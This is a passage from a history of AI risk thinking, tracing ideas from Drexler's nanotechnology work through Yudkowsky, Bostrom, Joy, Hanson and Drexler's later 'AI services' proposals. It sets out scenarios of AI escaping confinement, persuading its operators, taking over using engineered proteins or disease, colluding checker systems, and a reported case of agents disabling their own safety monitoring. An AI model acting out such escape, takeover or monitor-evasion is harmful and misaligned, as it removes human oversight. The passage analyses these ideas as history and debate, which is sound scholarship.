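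Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who later started an AI company, led the session on runaway AI. In notes the Foresight Institute published beforehand, he asked people to assume that human-level AI would arrive in five to thirty years, by design or by accident. It could then improve its own intelligence and reprogram its main goals. Voss found it hard to see how people could "contain, control, or outsmart it", since it might act directly or persuade people to act for it. His best suggestion was to imagine ourselves in its place and ask what morality a rational mind would arrive at. This assumes that reasoning well leads to good values, an assumption Yudkowsky was about to abandon.

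J. Storrs Hall, who moderated sci.nanotech, led a session on machine ethics and doubted that fixed rules would work. He argued that a superhuman AI would get around its rules just as companies hire the cleverest people they can find to get around tax laws. He wanted machines that could see for themselves why something was right, but admitted that ethics is hard to program because philosophers could not agree on what it is. In these notes, Hall named Asimov and Moravec as his predecessors, but not Minsky or Drexler.

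Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, went to the gathering hoping to meet people who wanted the Singularity soon. In *Re: Confronting The Singularity Conference*, Atkins (2000) reported finding "VERY FEW" of them. He thought the event was excellent for meeting people, but was disappointed that Foresight seemed to want to stay with nanotechnology and leave other routes to the Singularity alone. The programme had tentatively listed Minsky for a session called "Art of War", but Atkins reported that he did not come.

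At the gathering, Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, whom he later married, talked with Yudkowsky about starting an organisation. On 27 July 2000 the three founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with the stated purpose of creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Foresight had brought them together, but its lack of interest in AI gave them a reason to set up separately. The institute began as a project to build a superhuman AI, with safety as a design requirement, and its founders did not intend to slow anyone's work on AI.

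### Which ideas came from Drexler or Minsky

The singularitarians had access to *Engines of Creation*. Yudkowsky named it in *The Plan to Singularity*, though he dated it to 1984. In January 2001, people on the Extropians' list quoted its passage on AI and active shields in the discussion where Yudkowsky compared the two risks. In *Re: Active Shields/Paradox/Drexler on AI Shields*, Butler (2001) offered to forward a reader's comments to the people preparing a new edition. Not all readers accepted what Drexler said about AI. *Why the future needs Bill Joy* is by a reader who went to work in AI and then criticised the book's forecasts to Drexler, who "backed down from it, a little".

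Readers could easily have gone beyond Drexler's account of Lenat's program EURISKO. In his plan, Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and the only attempt anyone had made at a true artificial mind. He may have first heard of it from Drexler, who gave it several pages, but he had also studied Lenat's own papers. He concluded from them that building a mind would take a great deal of hard programming.

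The record is much clearer on confinement. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, read Drexler as arguing that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Drexler had designed his sealed laboratories to hold dangerous replicators, but a mind, unlike a replicator, can choose what to tell people outside. Vinge thought confinement could not work, because a machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it, which was Drexler's own figure for thinking machines, would have years by its own clock to find advice that would get it released. Yudkowsky took part in Hanson's 1998 discussion of this essay, so he very probably knew the argument.

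Yudkowsky proposed replacing the active shield with what he called the Sysop, after the system operators who ran computer networks. It would be a superintelligence with enough control over the physical world to stop anyone from harming anyone else, whether with replicators or with another AI. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a recollection published more than two decades later, describes him presenting the idea to an audience of five at a Foresight event in about 2001. The idea was certainly in circulation by August 2001. A critic in the discussion *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who would need to know what everybody wanted. The critic also objected that the Sysop could guarantee safety only by keeping people within a limited space, though humanity might need to spread out to survive a danger the Sysop had missed. One reply was that the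 scenario would happen only if a Friendly AI decided it was best, and that the AI could change its mind later. Safety would then depend entirely on the AI's goals, since nobody else could reverse its decision.

Yudkowsky had moved far from Drexler on this point. Drexler wanted many AI systems to check one another, but Yudkowsky wrote that it would not make "the slightest impact" on an AI's trustworthiness whether it was alone or in a group, or how much power it had. He argued that power corrupts people because evolution shaped them to win struggles within small tribes, and that nobody would build that tendency into a machine. Even if he was right about corruption, dividing power can also guard against mistakes. Drexler's bridge had spare cables because cables break, and a second AI might likewise catch a mistake in the first.

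They also differed over who should be in charge. Drexler's leading force was a government or an alliance of democracies. Yudkowsky asked in his plan who should decide how to program the last AI, and answered, "Well, me, of course." He then said more generally that it should be whoever understood the AI best. He thought these were engineering questions, and that a vote by the directors, the government or the whole planet would only make the answers worse. In both schemes, whoever develops the technology first decides what happens to everyone else. But Bostrom had drawn the same conclusion about nanotechnology in 1997, and anyone who knew the history of the atomic bomb could have drawn it too.

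Drexler and Yudkowsky both wanted to change the order in which technologies arrive. Drexler had called for delaying particular threats. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky preferred "selective support", which meant helping the projects that took Friendliness seriously. Support is easier for a small charity, which can fund projects but cannot stop them.

| Idea | Early singularitarian use | Older source | Evidence of influence |
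|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes granted wrongly | *Creating Friendly AI* describes the Riemann hypothesis disaster; no known citation of Minsky's afterword | Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*; Wiener (1964) | Similarity |
| EURISKO | Yudkowsky's plan discusses Lenat's papers and names *Engines* in another connection | Lenat's papers | Citation of Lenat; access to Drexler |
| Million-fold speed | Vinge uses the figure against Drexler's case for confinement; Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 of thinking "millions of times faster", with no source | John von Neumann compared neurons with electronic parts in 1958 | Access |
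| Sealed laboratories and confined AI | Vinge cites Drexler and disagrees | Laboratories that contain dangerous microbes | Citation |
| Active shields and the Sysop | Yudkowsky uses Drexler's term and rejects the shield | Protective machines in Williamson's *With Folded Hands* and in *Colossus* | Citation for the shield; access for the Sysop |
| The leading force and the first AI project | No known citation of *Engines* for this idea | The Manhattan Project; Good on the first ultraintelligent machine | Access |
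| Targeted delay and selective support | No known citation of *Engines* for this idea | Biologists' pause on some genetic experiments in the 1970s | Access |

Drexler is a documented source for two of these ideas, and in both cases the singularitarians cited him to disagree with him. There is no comparable evidence of Minsky's influence. None of the eight Yudkowsky emails discussed here mentions Minsky, although they cover the years when Yudkowsky went from wanting a superintelligence regardless of the consequences to asking how to make one safe.

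Yudkowsky finished *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. Drexler wrote that with it the Singularity Institute had made a start on "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in what people understood about the future. He had left this gap himself in 1986, when he did not explain how people could recognise a trustworthy machine. His praise committed him to little, since he said only that the institute had begun. But it was valuable to an institute less than a year old, run by people with no academic standing, much as Minsky's foreword had been valuable to Drexler. Yudkowsky had already written in *The Plan to Singularity* that the laboratories working on assemblers might take singularitarians more seriously if they had Drexler's endorsement.

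## From replicators to superintelligence, 2000 to 2026

In April 2000, a month before Yudkowsky met his co-founders at Foresight's gathering, *Wired* published Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, which argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humanity an endangered species. It reached far more people than anything the singularitarians had written. Over the next two decades, people who worried about human extinction came to fear AI much more than replicators. Nanotechnology stayed in their arguments mainly as something an AI might use.

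### Bill Joy's case for giving up research

Joy began to worry about intelligent machines in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. One passage described a future in which people left more and more decisions to machines, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy turned the page and found that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions were criminally insane, but saw some merit in the passage.

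Joy's ideas about nanotechnology came from Drexler. He had read *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s and felt "a sense of calm", because a future of abundance seemed to be on its way whatever he did. Physicists later persuaded him that the technology would not work any time soon. In 1999 one of them told him that electronic parts made of single molecules had become practical, so he went back to the book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. Joy had spoken about ethics at Foresight's 1989 conference, and if even he had forgotten most of the warnings, many other readers probably had too.

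Joy quoted Drexler's description of gray goo at length. He also took up Drexler's point that replicators, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials, and applied it to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, arguing that small groups could misuse any of them with knowledge alone. He warned that each could also produce something that copies itself, so "one bot can become many", whereas a bomb goes off only once.

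This made AI look like another kind of replicator. Joy feared that once the first intelligent robot existed, it would be a small step to a robot species that would make improved copies of itself and replace us. Yudkowsky was beginning to ask how a machine's goals might go wrong, but Joy said little about this, even though a single powerful machine with badly chosen goals could do enormous harm without copying itself.

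Joy found Drexler's safeguards naive and thought active shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. The only realistic alternative he saw was what he called relinquishment, in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His example was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the 1972 treaty banned them. The example is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for almost twenty years, much as Drexler expected repressive states to behave under a ban. Joy admitted that inspectors would have a harder job with his three technologies, because companies were developing them for sale.

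He expected the breakthrough needed for assemblers within about twenty years, and computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030. The first date has passed without an assembler, but the second forecast has held up much better. That difference explains much of why people's fears moved from replicators to superintelligence.

### Bostrom ranks the dangers

In April 2001, Nick Bostrom gave Foresight's Senior Associates a more systematic account of what might end humanity. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, the published version, defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of such a disaster below 25 per cent. He then listed the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. The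 first six were

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the end of the computer simulation we live in, if we live in one
4. a badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered disease
6. an accident with nanotechnology, or gray goo.

Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion and did not calculate it. He put deliberate misuse first because destructive replicators seemed to him easier to design than active shields and harder to control than nuclear weapons. He took these reasons largely from Drexler, whom he cited. He also cited the argument that nanotechnology would give an advantage to whoever struck first, an argument that had made Yudkowsky despair of active shields.

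He was more worried about AI than its fourth place suggests. His paper also lists superintelligence among the disasters that people might survive, such as a machine that takes over and carries out faulty goals, or a small group that uses one to rule everyone else. His example of a fatal mistake was a version of the Riemann hypothesis disaster, and he referred readers to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* for a fuller analysis. The paper also cited Drexler on replicators.

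Bostrom's main proposal was differential technological development, which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He argued that nobody can permanently ban a profitable technology, but that people can affect the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted defences against replicators to come before many countries could build replicators, and vaccines to come before new biological weapons. In 1986 Drexler had asked for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" for the same purpose. Bostrom cited *Engines* several times in the paper, though not for this idea. He had read the book, but he had also spent years among Extropians who often discussed such questions.

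The principle is hard to apply to a technology that is both dangerous and protective. Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to hurry. His reason was the one Yudkowsky had given on the Extropians' list in January 2001, that a superintelligence could help with the dangers of nanotechnology but not the other way round. This justified hurrying only if assemblers might otherwise arrive before superintelligence. As that became less likely, the case for hurrying became much weaker, but the dangers of superintelligence remained.

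### Nanotechnology as the AI's tool

Anyone who believed both technologies were possible had another reason to worry more about AI. If a superintelligence could invent assemblers, whoever built the superintelligence would soon face the dangers of both, even if human engineers never solved the problems that chemists had raised.

Yudkowsky (2008) worked this out in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. He was answering the objection that a fast mind could act only as fast as human hands could carry out its orders. He replied that such a mind would look for the shortest path to faster hands, citing *Nanosystems* for molecular tools that would perform more than a million operations a second.

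Yudkowsky imagined one way an AI could build molecular machines. It learns to design proteins that fold into the shapes it needs, emails the DNA sequences to companies that make such molecules to order, and pays or tricks somebody into mixing the contents of the vials. The proteins assemble into a crude machine that takes instructions, perhaps from sound waves, and builds better machines. Yudkowsky thought this might take about a week. A mind that thought a million times faster than a person would experience that week as some 19,000 years, which would give it plenty of time to plan the next step.

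This is the route Drexler proposed in 1981, from designed proteins to tougher machines, but with an AI doing the engineering. The AI in the story destroys people without hostility, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Gray goo would consume the living world for the same reason, but it can't plan, so the defenders in Drexler's scenario had some hope of outwitting it.

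Robin Hanson thought the weak point was the idea that one project could pull so far ahead. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated at length how fast an AI might improve itself and whether the gains would stay with one project. Hanson devoted one of his posts to the future of manufacturing. He expected progress to come from many small innovations that firms would sell to one another or copy. If a project has 1 per cent of the world's research capacity and doubles it every month while everybody else stands still, it overtakes the rest of the world combined in about seven months. If everybody else gets the same improvements, its share stays at 1 per cent.

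Yudkowsky and Hanson were in effect disagreeing about Drexler's leading force. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to reach that position, and Hanson doubted that anyone would. Several companies have since stayed within months of one another, which favours Hanson so far. But Yudkowsky's claim was about AI that improves itself with little human help, so this record is only a partial test.

Bostrom also used nanotechnology in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to bring AI risk to a wide audience. In one scenario, an AI prepares in secret and then strikes everywhere at once, using tiny factories that produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots.

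### Does the argument need assemblers?

In *For FAI*, a discussion on LessWrong, someone who designed unusual arrangements of atoms for a living objected that nobody has shown that assemblers can exist. He had "a hard time believing" that only a lack of intelligence stops people from making an assembler out of a few bottles of ordinary chemicals. He compared the task to building whatever you like out of Lego by shaking the box blindfolded.

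He also pointed out that the equation governing atoms becomes extremely hard to solve as the number of particles grows. Describing one electron on a coarse grid, with ten points in each of three directions, takes a thousand numbers. Describing ten electrons takes 10³⁰, because the description has to cover every combination of positions. No computer could store that many numbers, and a superintelligence would have the same limit.

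But chemists hardly ever need the exact solution. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately by learning from known shapes, without solving the equation. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky remarked that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he had heard less of this since AlphaFold. He was right that one step of his scenario had turned out easier than those critics thought. There is no such evidence for the later steps, from proteins to hard machines that work without water.

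The more common reply is that the AI needs some fast route to physical power, and assemblers are only one example. A superintelligence might find several others, including some nobody has thought of. If Drexler had never written about nanotechnology, people would have left it off their lists of dangers, but a superintelligence could still have discovered it. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test. Garfinkel complained in 1990 that whenever a chemist ruled out one of Drexler's designs, Drexler could propose another. Likewise, nobody can rule out every route an AI might take.

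In the original scenario, assemblers gave the AI both a weapon and factories, so it no longer needed people to run power stations and make computer chips. An engineered disease could kill people but would not do their work. An AI without assemblers would have to wait until robots could keep its machines running, and people might notice something wrong in the meantime.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a general audience. They argued that people can predict the result of a contest without predicting the moves, as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing how. In their one detailed illustration, an AI called Sable escapes onto the internet and releases an engineered disease, and people come to depend on AI and robots as their numbers fall. Exotic molecular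 machines appear only late in the story, so a reader who thinks assemblers are impossible can reject the ending without rejecting the takeover.

Researchers who still study assemblers now often worry about them partly because of AI. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, assessed how atomically precise manufacturing, the newer name for Drexler's technology, would affect society if it proved feasible. They expected it to benefit the environment and increase material wealth, but counted its effect on AI as harmful. Others treat the technology as a sign of how fast AI might change everything. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop things like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI's newsletter urges people to think harder about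 what such feats would require, the same question chemists put to Drexler in the 1980s.

### Drexler at Oxford

Drexler also moved from nanotechnology to AI. By January 2015 he was a visitor at the Oxford Martin School, and he later became a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran until Oxford closed it in 2024. Drexler and Bostrom had offices across the hall from each other.

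At first people still consulted Drexler about nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* records a meeting with Dario Amodei, who was then advising the grant-maker and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Drexler did not expect factories like those he had described in *Nanosystems* within ten years, although he thought a well-organised project could possibly build one in that time. He suggested starting with something like a 3D printer made of biological molecules and working in liquid. Its moving head would uncover chosen spots on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would stick to them. This design avoids Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem because the head would not have to pick up or release anything.

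Three months later, in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) asked how people might use a superintelligence safely before they knew how to control one. He proposed compressing a learning system until little remained but its ability to learn, then giving it only the information it needed for a particular problem. In 1986 he had proposed keeping dangerous replicators in a sealed laboratory and letting out only information, but now he wanted to control the information that went in. This partly answers Vinge's objection that a confined mind could talk its way out, because a mind that knows nothing about people would find it harder to manipulate them.

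In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) said his work on AI began when he and Minsky "had some discussions on AI safety around 1990" and Minsky told him to write them up. He had only just written up developed versions of those ideas, after "decades of procrastination". This is the most direct evidence that Minsky contributed to Drexler's thinking about AI risk, but Drexler was recalling discussions from nearly thirty years earlier and did not say which ideas were whose.

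He added that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and "now it's the other way around".

### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a report of about two hundred pages, grew out of documents Drexler had been sharing with AI safety researchers since December 2016. He thought they were wrong to picture advanced AI as a single agent that pursues a goal across the whole future of the world and rewrites itself to pursue it better. He saw that research teams at companies were instead building systems that perform tasks.

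Drexler argued that an intelligence explosion does not require a machine that alters itself. If AI can eventually do every task that people do, it can do the tasks that make up AI research. Researchers will therefore automate their own work piece by piece, and each improvement will speed up the next. One set of programs will design, train and test another, and the programs being built need not be able to build others. He called the result comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that together can do anything, including develop new services.

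Drexler's favourite example was translation. A translator does better work if it knows more history, chemistry and psychology, so the ideal translation system would know almost everything, but it would still only turn one piece of text into another. Drexler used this example to distinguish knowledge from ambition, which people tend to confuse because human experts have both.

Drexler made the same point about goals. Bostrom and others had argued that nearly any goal gives a machine reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it achieve more. Drexler replied that this holds for goals without limits. A system that has to finish a translation by noon, using a fixed amount of computing power, gains nothing from taking over a power station. As the Riemann hypothesis example shows, the limit has to cover the means as well as the request. His answer works if people set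 such limits every time and the machine can't get round them.

The plan closely resembles the Agora that Drexler and Miller had proposed in the 1980s. Both consist of many specialised programs with no single mind in charge, and in both, customers decide what the programs do. But programs in the Agora would have survived by earning money, whereas developers test the services and choose which to release. That gives people more control, provided they understand what they are testing. Drexler wrote in the preface that he had made little effort to credit ideas, so the report is a poor guide to how much Miller or Minsky influenced him.

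He also had a better answer than in 1986 to the danger that the checkers might cooperate with each other. Some systems would compete to propose solutions, and others would compete to find faults in them. The systems would differ in knowledge and jobs, and the critics would keep no memory of earlier rounds. A program like TIT FOR TAT can reward cooperation because it remembers its partner's last move, but a critic without that memory can't. Similar systems might still cooperate without any memory, because two copies of one program can each work out what the other will do. Developers often use copies of the same model to check its work because that is cheaper than training a different one.

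### Would people build agents anyway?

Drexler argued that general agents would offer nothing that a good set of services could not. Critics replied that people would still want agents. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already made this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that an AI that acts for itself doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step and can choose what to look at and learn next. Other readers pointed out that somebody who wants more money would want a machine that earns it without supervision.

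Suppose a job has a hundred steps, the AI needs a minute for each, and a person needs ten minutes to approve one. With approval at every step, the job takes more than eighteen hours. With none, it takes an hour and forty minutes, so a company that insists on approvals would fall far behind one that doesn't. If a person checks only every tenth step, the job takes three hours and twenty minutes. Drexler relied on this kind of compromise, expecting people to keep the large decisions, which unfold slowly, and leave small ones to the machines. Whether they will depends on how close the competition is, since a company or an army that is losing may consider even a three-hour job too slow.

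Drexler never said that nobody would build agents. In the 2018 talk he called them useful products and gave self-driving cars as an example. He also thought that good services could make dangerous agents easier to build. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide on the EA Forum, lists when people would still want agents among the questions he leaves open. A commenter there asked why anyone should trust a man with such a poor record of long-term prediction. Another replied that Drexler had correctly expected a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, and had since almost stopped saying when things would happen.

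AI agents are now widespread, and neither Drexler nor his critics described them quite correctly. Drexler was right that most would do limited jobs for customers, often in teams where some systems plan the work, some do parts of it and others check it, but his critics were right that customers would leave them to work alone for hours. Drexler had also expected specialised systems, but a single general model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions. He acknowledged this in 2023, and wrote that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought and that somebody would probably build them.

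Agents given limited jobs have not always stayed within limits, either. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), ABC News reported two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. The cases do not refute Drexler, who wanted other systems and people to watch each component because no component is reliable. But his plan fails if the components can switch off that monitoring.

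### Drexler's recent writing

Drexler now works at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, according to *About the Author*. Since 2024 he has published most of his ideas in a newsletter, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* draws together twenty-seven of its articles. Anthropic's model Claude found and summarised their main ideas, and Drexler directed the revisions and edited the result, which is roughly how he thinks people should use AI.

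He starts from the idea that intelligence is "a resource, not an entity". The important question is therefore what people will do with AI, and he compares a good answer to how institutions sent astronauts to the Moon. Competing teams propose plans, leaders choose among them, separate units carry out limited parts, and inspectors report problems. No single member of such an organisation has to understand everything or be trustworthy. He thinks AI could fill every role except choosing between plans, which people would do with AI advice.

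Drexler has changed his mind about international competition. In 1986 he wanted the democracies to keep a lead large enough for them to be careful. In May 2025 he published "Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race", an article listed in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. He now argues that no country can be confident of winning, because none can know what its rivals have developed in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would go.

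He also argues that winning would be worth less than it seems. Suppose two powers each own half of everything, and AI could make the total a thousand times larger. If they share it, each becomes 1,000 times richer. A power that races becomes 1,800 times richer if it wins nine-tenths of the new total, and no richer if it loses. Drexler assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth about the same. Sharing then brings a gain of ln 1,000, or 6.9, and winning brings ln 1,800, or 7.5. Racing is better only if a power has more than a 92 per cent chance of winning, because 6.9 is 92 per cent of 7.5.

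The calculation leaves out fear. Whatever its own share, a government may race because it doubts that a richer rival would leave it alone. Drexler accepts this and proposes a new version of his 1986 remedy. Countries would use AI to build defences on a huge scale and let inspectors confirm that these were useless for attack. The plan would not protect them until the defences were ready.

Nanotechnology now plays only a small part in this account. Drexler still thinks atomically precise manufacturing could change industry as much as digital circuits changed computing, and he writes that the National Academies' committee endorsed its physical principles in 2006. His reading is generous, because the committee also concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well such systems would work.

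### Foresight's grants and the proteins of 2026

The Foresight Institute, which disappointed Brian Atkins in 2000 by wanting to stay with nanotechnology, has also turned towards AI. It still supports work on nanotechnology and longevity, but it now offers AI safety grants for research on computer security, on cryptography that keeps data private, on cooperation between many AI systems, and on brain-computer interfaces and brain emulation. The first three topics would have fitted easily into the papers that Miller and Drexler wrote in 1988. Miller and Christine Peterson developed some of the same ideas with Allison Duettmann, who leads the institute, in *Gaming the Future* (2022), which favours voluntary cooperation among many independent parties over control by a single power. Much of the AI safety work that Foresight funds follows Drexler's preference for systems that check one another.

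The book's forecast that AI would speed up molecular design is also coming true, at least in its first stage. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence that some of the proteins bound to each of five chosen targets. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026) that about 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets.

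A laboratory can tolerate a failure rate of nine in ten if it can test many designs. If each design has an 11 per cent chance of working, testing forty gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. A machine with ten different parts would need about four hundred tests if the laboratory could test each part separately. If it could test only complete machines, the chance that all ten parts worked in any one machine would be 0.11¹⁰, or less than one in three billion.

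Drexler's 1981 plan required proteins to hold reacting molecules in exact positions, which is also much harder than sticking to a target. OpenAI's models have taken over some of the design work at the start of that route, which is also the first step in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario. People still have to make and test the proteins at the speed of an ordinary laboratory, a delay that Drexler expected assemblers to remove.

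## Competing accounts of where AI risk thinking came from

Some authors trace the fear of AI to eminent scientists such as Alan Turing, who warned that machines might take control. Others trace it to transhumanist groups, whose members hoped to use technology to escape ageing and death. Minsky seems to belong to the first account and Drexler to the second, so the connection between them is a good test of both accounts.

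### Muehlhauser's timeline

Luke Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran the Singularity Institute, compiled a history of AI risk thinking in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that dates thirteen new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. They run from the English writer Samuel Butler's 1863 proposal that people destroy every machine to Vernor Vinge's 1993 argument that nobody could keep a superintelligence confined. Three of the thirteen come from I. J. Good. Minsky's 1984 afterword appears only as a cross-reference under Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, and the history does not mention Drexler or *Engines of Creation*.

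Muehlhauser was looking for new ideas rather than influence. When a reader suggested adding *The Terminator* because most people think of it when they hear about AI risk, he asked which important new ideas the film had contributed. That rule would let him leave out a book that everyone in the field had read, but it justifies omitting *Engines* only if Drexler had nothing new to say about AI in 1986, and two of the entries on his list are from after that year.

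One source of AI risk thinking is Hans Moravec's argument in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines threaten human existence but that people should rush to build them anyway. Moravec wrote that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster will strike sooner or later, and that a larger and more capable culture is more likely to survive it. If the risk of destruction is 10 per cent in the first century and growth halves it every century after that, the culture has about an 81 per cent chance of surviving forever. If the risk stays at 10 per cent, the chance of lasting even fifty centuries is about 0.5 per cent.

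Drexler had already made the general argument. He thought AI might displace humanity, but he wanted automated engineers to design a defence against replicators. His version gives a better reason for urgency, because he expected replicators within decades, whereas the Sun will not expand for billions of years. Another problem with Moravec's reasoning is that it would favour building the machines even if they destroyed humanity 99 times in 100, because if a constant risk makes extinction certain in the end, any chance of surviving forever is an improvement. This troubled him less than it would most people, because he counted machines as humanity's heirs. Moravec had reviewed *Engines* in 1986, so he could have taken the idea from Drexler, though he had been thinking about the future of robots for years.

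Drexler came close to Vinge's argument about confinement in his note about machines that persuade people, but he did not draw Vinge's conclusion. Vinge was partly answering Drexler, and Muehlhauser left out *Engines*, so his account includes Vinge's reply but not the proposal that prompted it.

Some of Drexler's fears were older than his book. In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that a country guided by a superior machine would come to dominate the world. Cade also noticed that a government that restricted the machine's information would get worse advice, while one that told it everything would in effect hand over the country. Drexler's leading force faces much the same choice. But Drexler also argued that rulers with AI would no longer need their subjects, and that people could use many AI systems to check one another. Neither idea is among Muehlhauser's thirteen, so under his own rule *Engines*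 probably deserved a place on his list.

Muehlhauser wrote that these ideas developed "as they passed from mind to mind". He also told a reader that the history might help to show how often people reach such conclusions independently. A list of dates cannot distinguish influence from independent discovery, because it shows that Good wrote before Vinge but not whether Vinge had read him. Muehlhauser ended his history in 1993, two years after the Extropians' email list opened, and added only that its members had proposed many new ideas there. He therefore left out the period when Drexler's readers had the most opportunity to influence the field.

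### The line through Turing, Wiener and Good

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, emphasised the scientists in *Human Compatible* (2019). Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control. In 1959 Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes, described machines designing better machines. He thought the result might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1960 Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want.

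These scientists also considered how simple safeguards might fail. Some people had suggested switching off a dangerous machine's power. In 1970 Good answered that the machine could recommend its own operators, ask for them to be well paid, and choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He concluded that people should pay attention to the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians. Good's account came sixteen years before *Engines* and is more specific about how a machine might escape control than anything Drexler wrote there. In 1974 the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi added that Asimov's rule against harming people would fail unless the robot had almost infinite knowledge of what is good and bad for them.

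Most of the arguments were in print before Drexler wrote about AI, but nobody worked on them full time. Minsky, Good and the others each published a few pages and went back to their main research. In 1970 Good called for an association to study the subject, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. No such association appeared for at least two decades. Minsky was better placed than almost anyone to start the work, but there is no sign that he asked any of his students to pursue it.

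The people who eventually worked on the problem full-time knew little of this literature. As late as 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major earlier works to cite. Good's idea reached the singularitarians mainly through Vinge, who quoted him in 1993. The scientists clearly had these ideas first, but that alone is not evidence that they influenced the field's founders.

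They were also less separate from popular fiction than this account suggests. Turing compared machines taking control to what happens in Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*, and Wiener and Minsky also used stories to explain the danger.

### The transhumanist line

W. Patrick McCray gives Drexler a much larger part. In *The Visioneers* (2013), he used "visioneers" to mean people who combine a grand vision of the future with detailed engineering studies. His two main examples are Drexler and Gerard O'Neill, both of whom believed their plans refuted *The Limits to Growth*, according to Times Higher Education's *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*. For his 2012 essay on the same people, McCray drew on interviews with Drexler, Christine Peterson, Mark Miller, Robin Hanson and others. He described *Engines* as the canonical text of a community whose members might never meet but had all read the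 same books.

McCray also explains where such a community got its money. Drexler worked largely outside the universities and federal grants that support most American scientists. James Bennett, who helped start the Foresight Institute, told McCray about a typical donor, a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when his company went public and gave a few thousand. The Singularity Institute later relied on similar people, including Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who gave it $100,000 in 2006. This helps explain why Drexler's circle could support an organisation for AI safety when university scientists had not. A wealthy programmer could fund one without asking a committee of specialists.

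McCray is less helpful on how enthusiasm turned into fear. He writes that visioneers mostly asked whether a technology was possible, and rarely whether anyone needed it. That fits O'Neill's space colonies better than Drexler, who spent much of *Engines* on how his own technology might kill everyone. McCray treats AI as another technology that excited the visioneers. He can explain why a young reader would be drawn to Drexler's circle, but not why that reader might leave it frightened.

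Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres are far more critical. In 2024 they published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Cosmism began in nineteenth-century Russia as a hope for space travel and the conquest of death. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. In an encyclopedia entry titled *TESCREAL*, Torres argues that the race to build artificial general intelligence came out of this movement, which dates from the early 1990s and has roots in twentieth-century eugenics.

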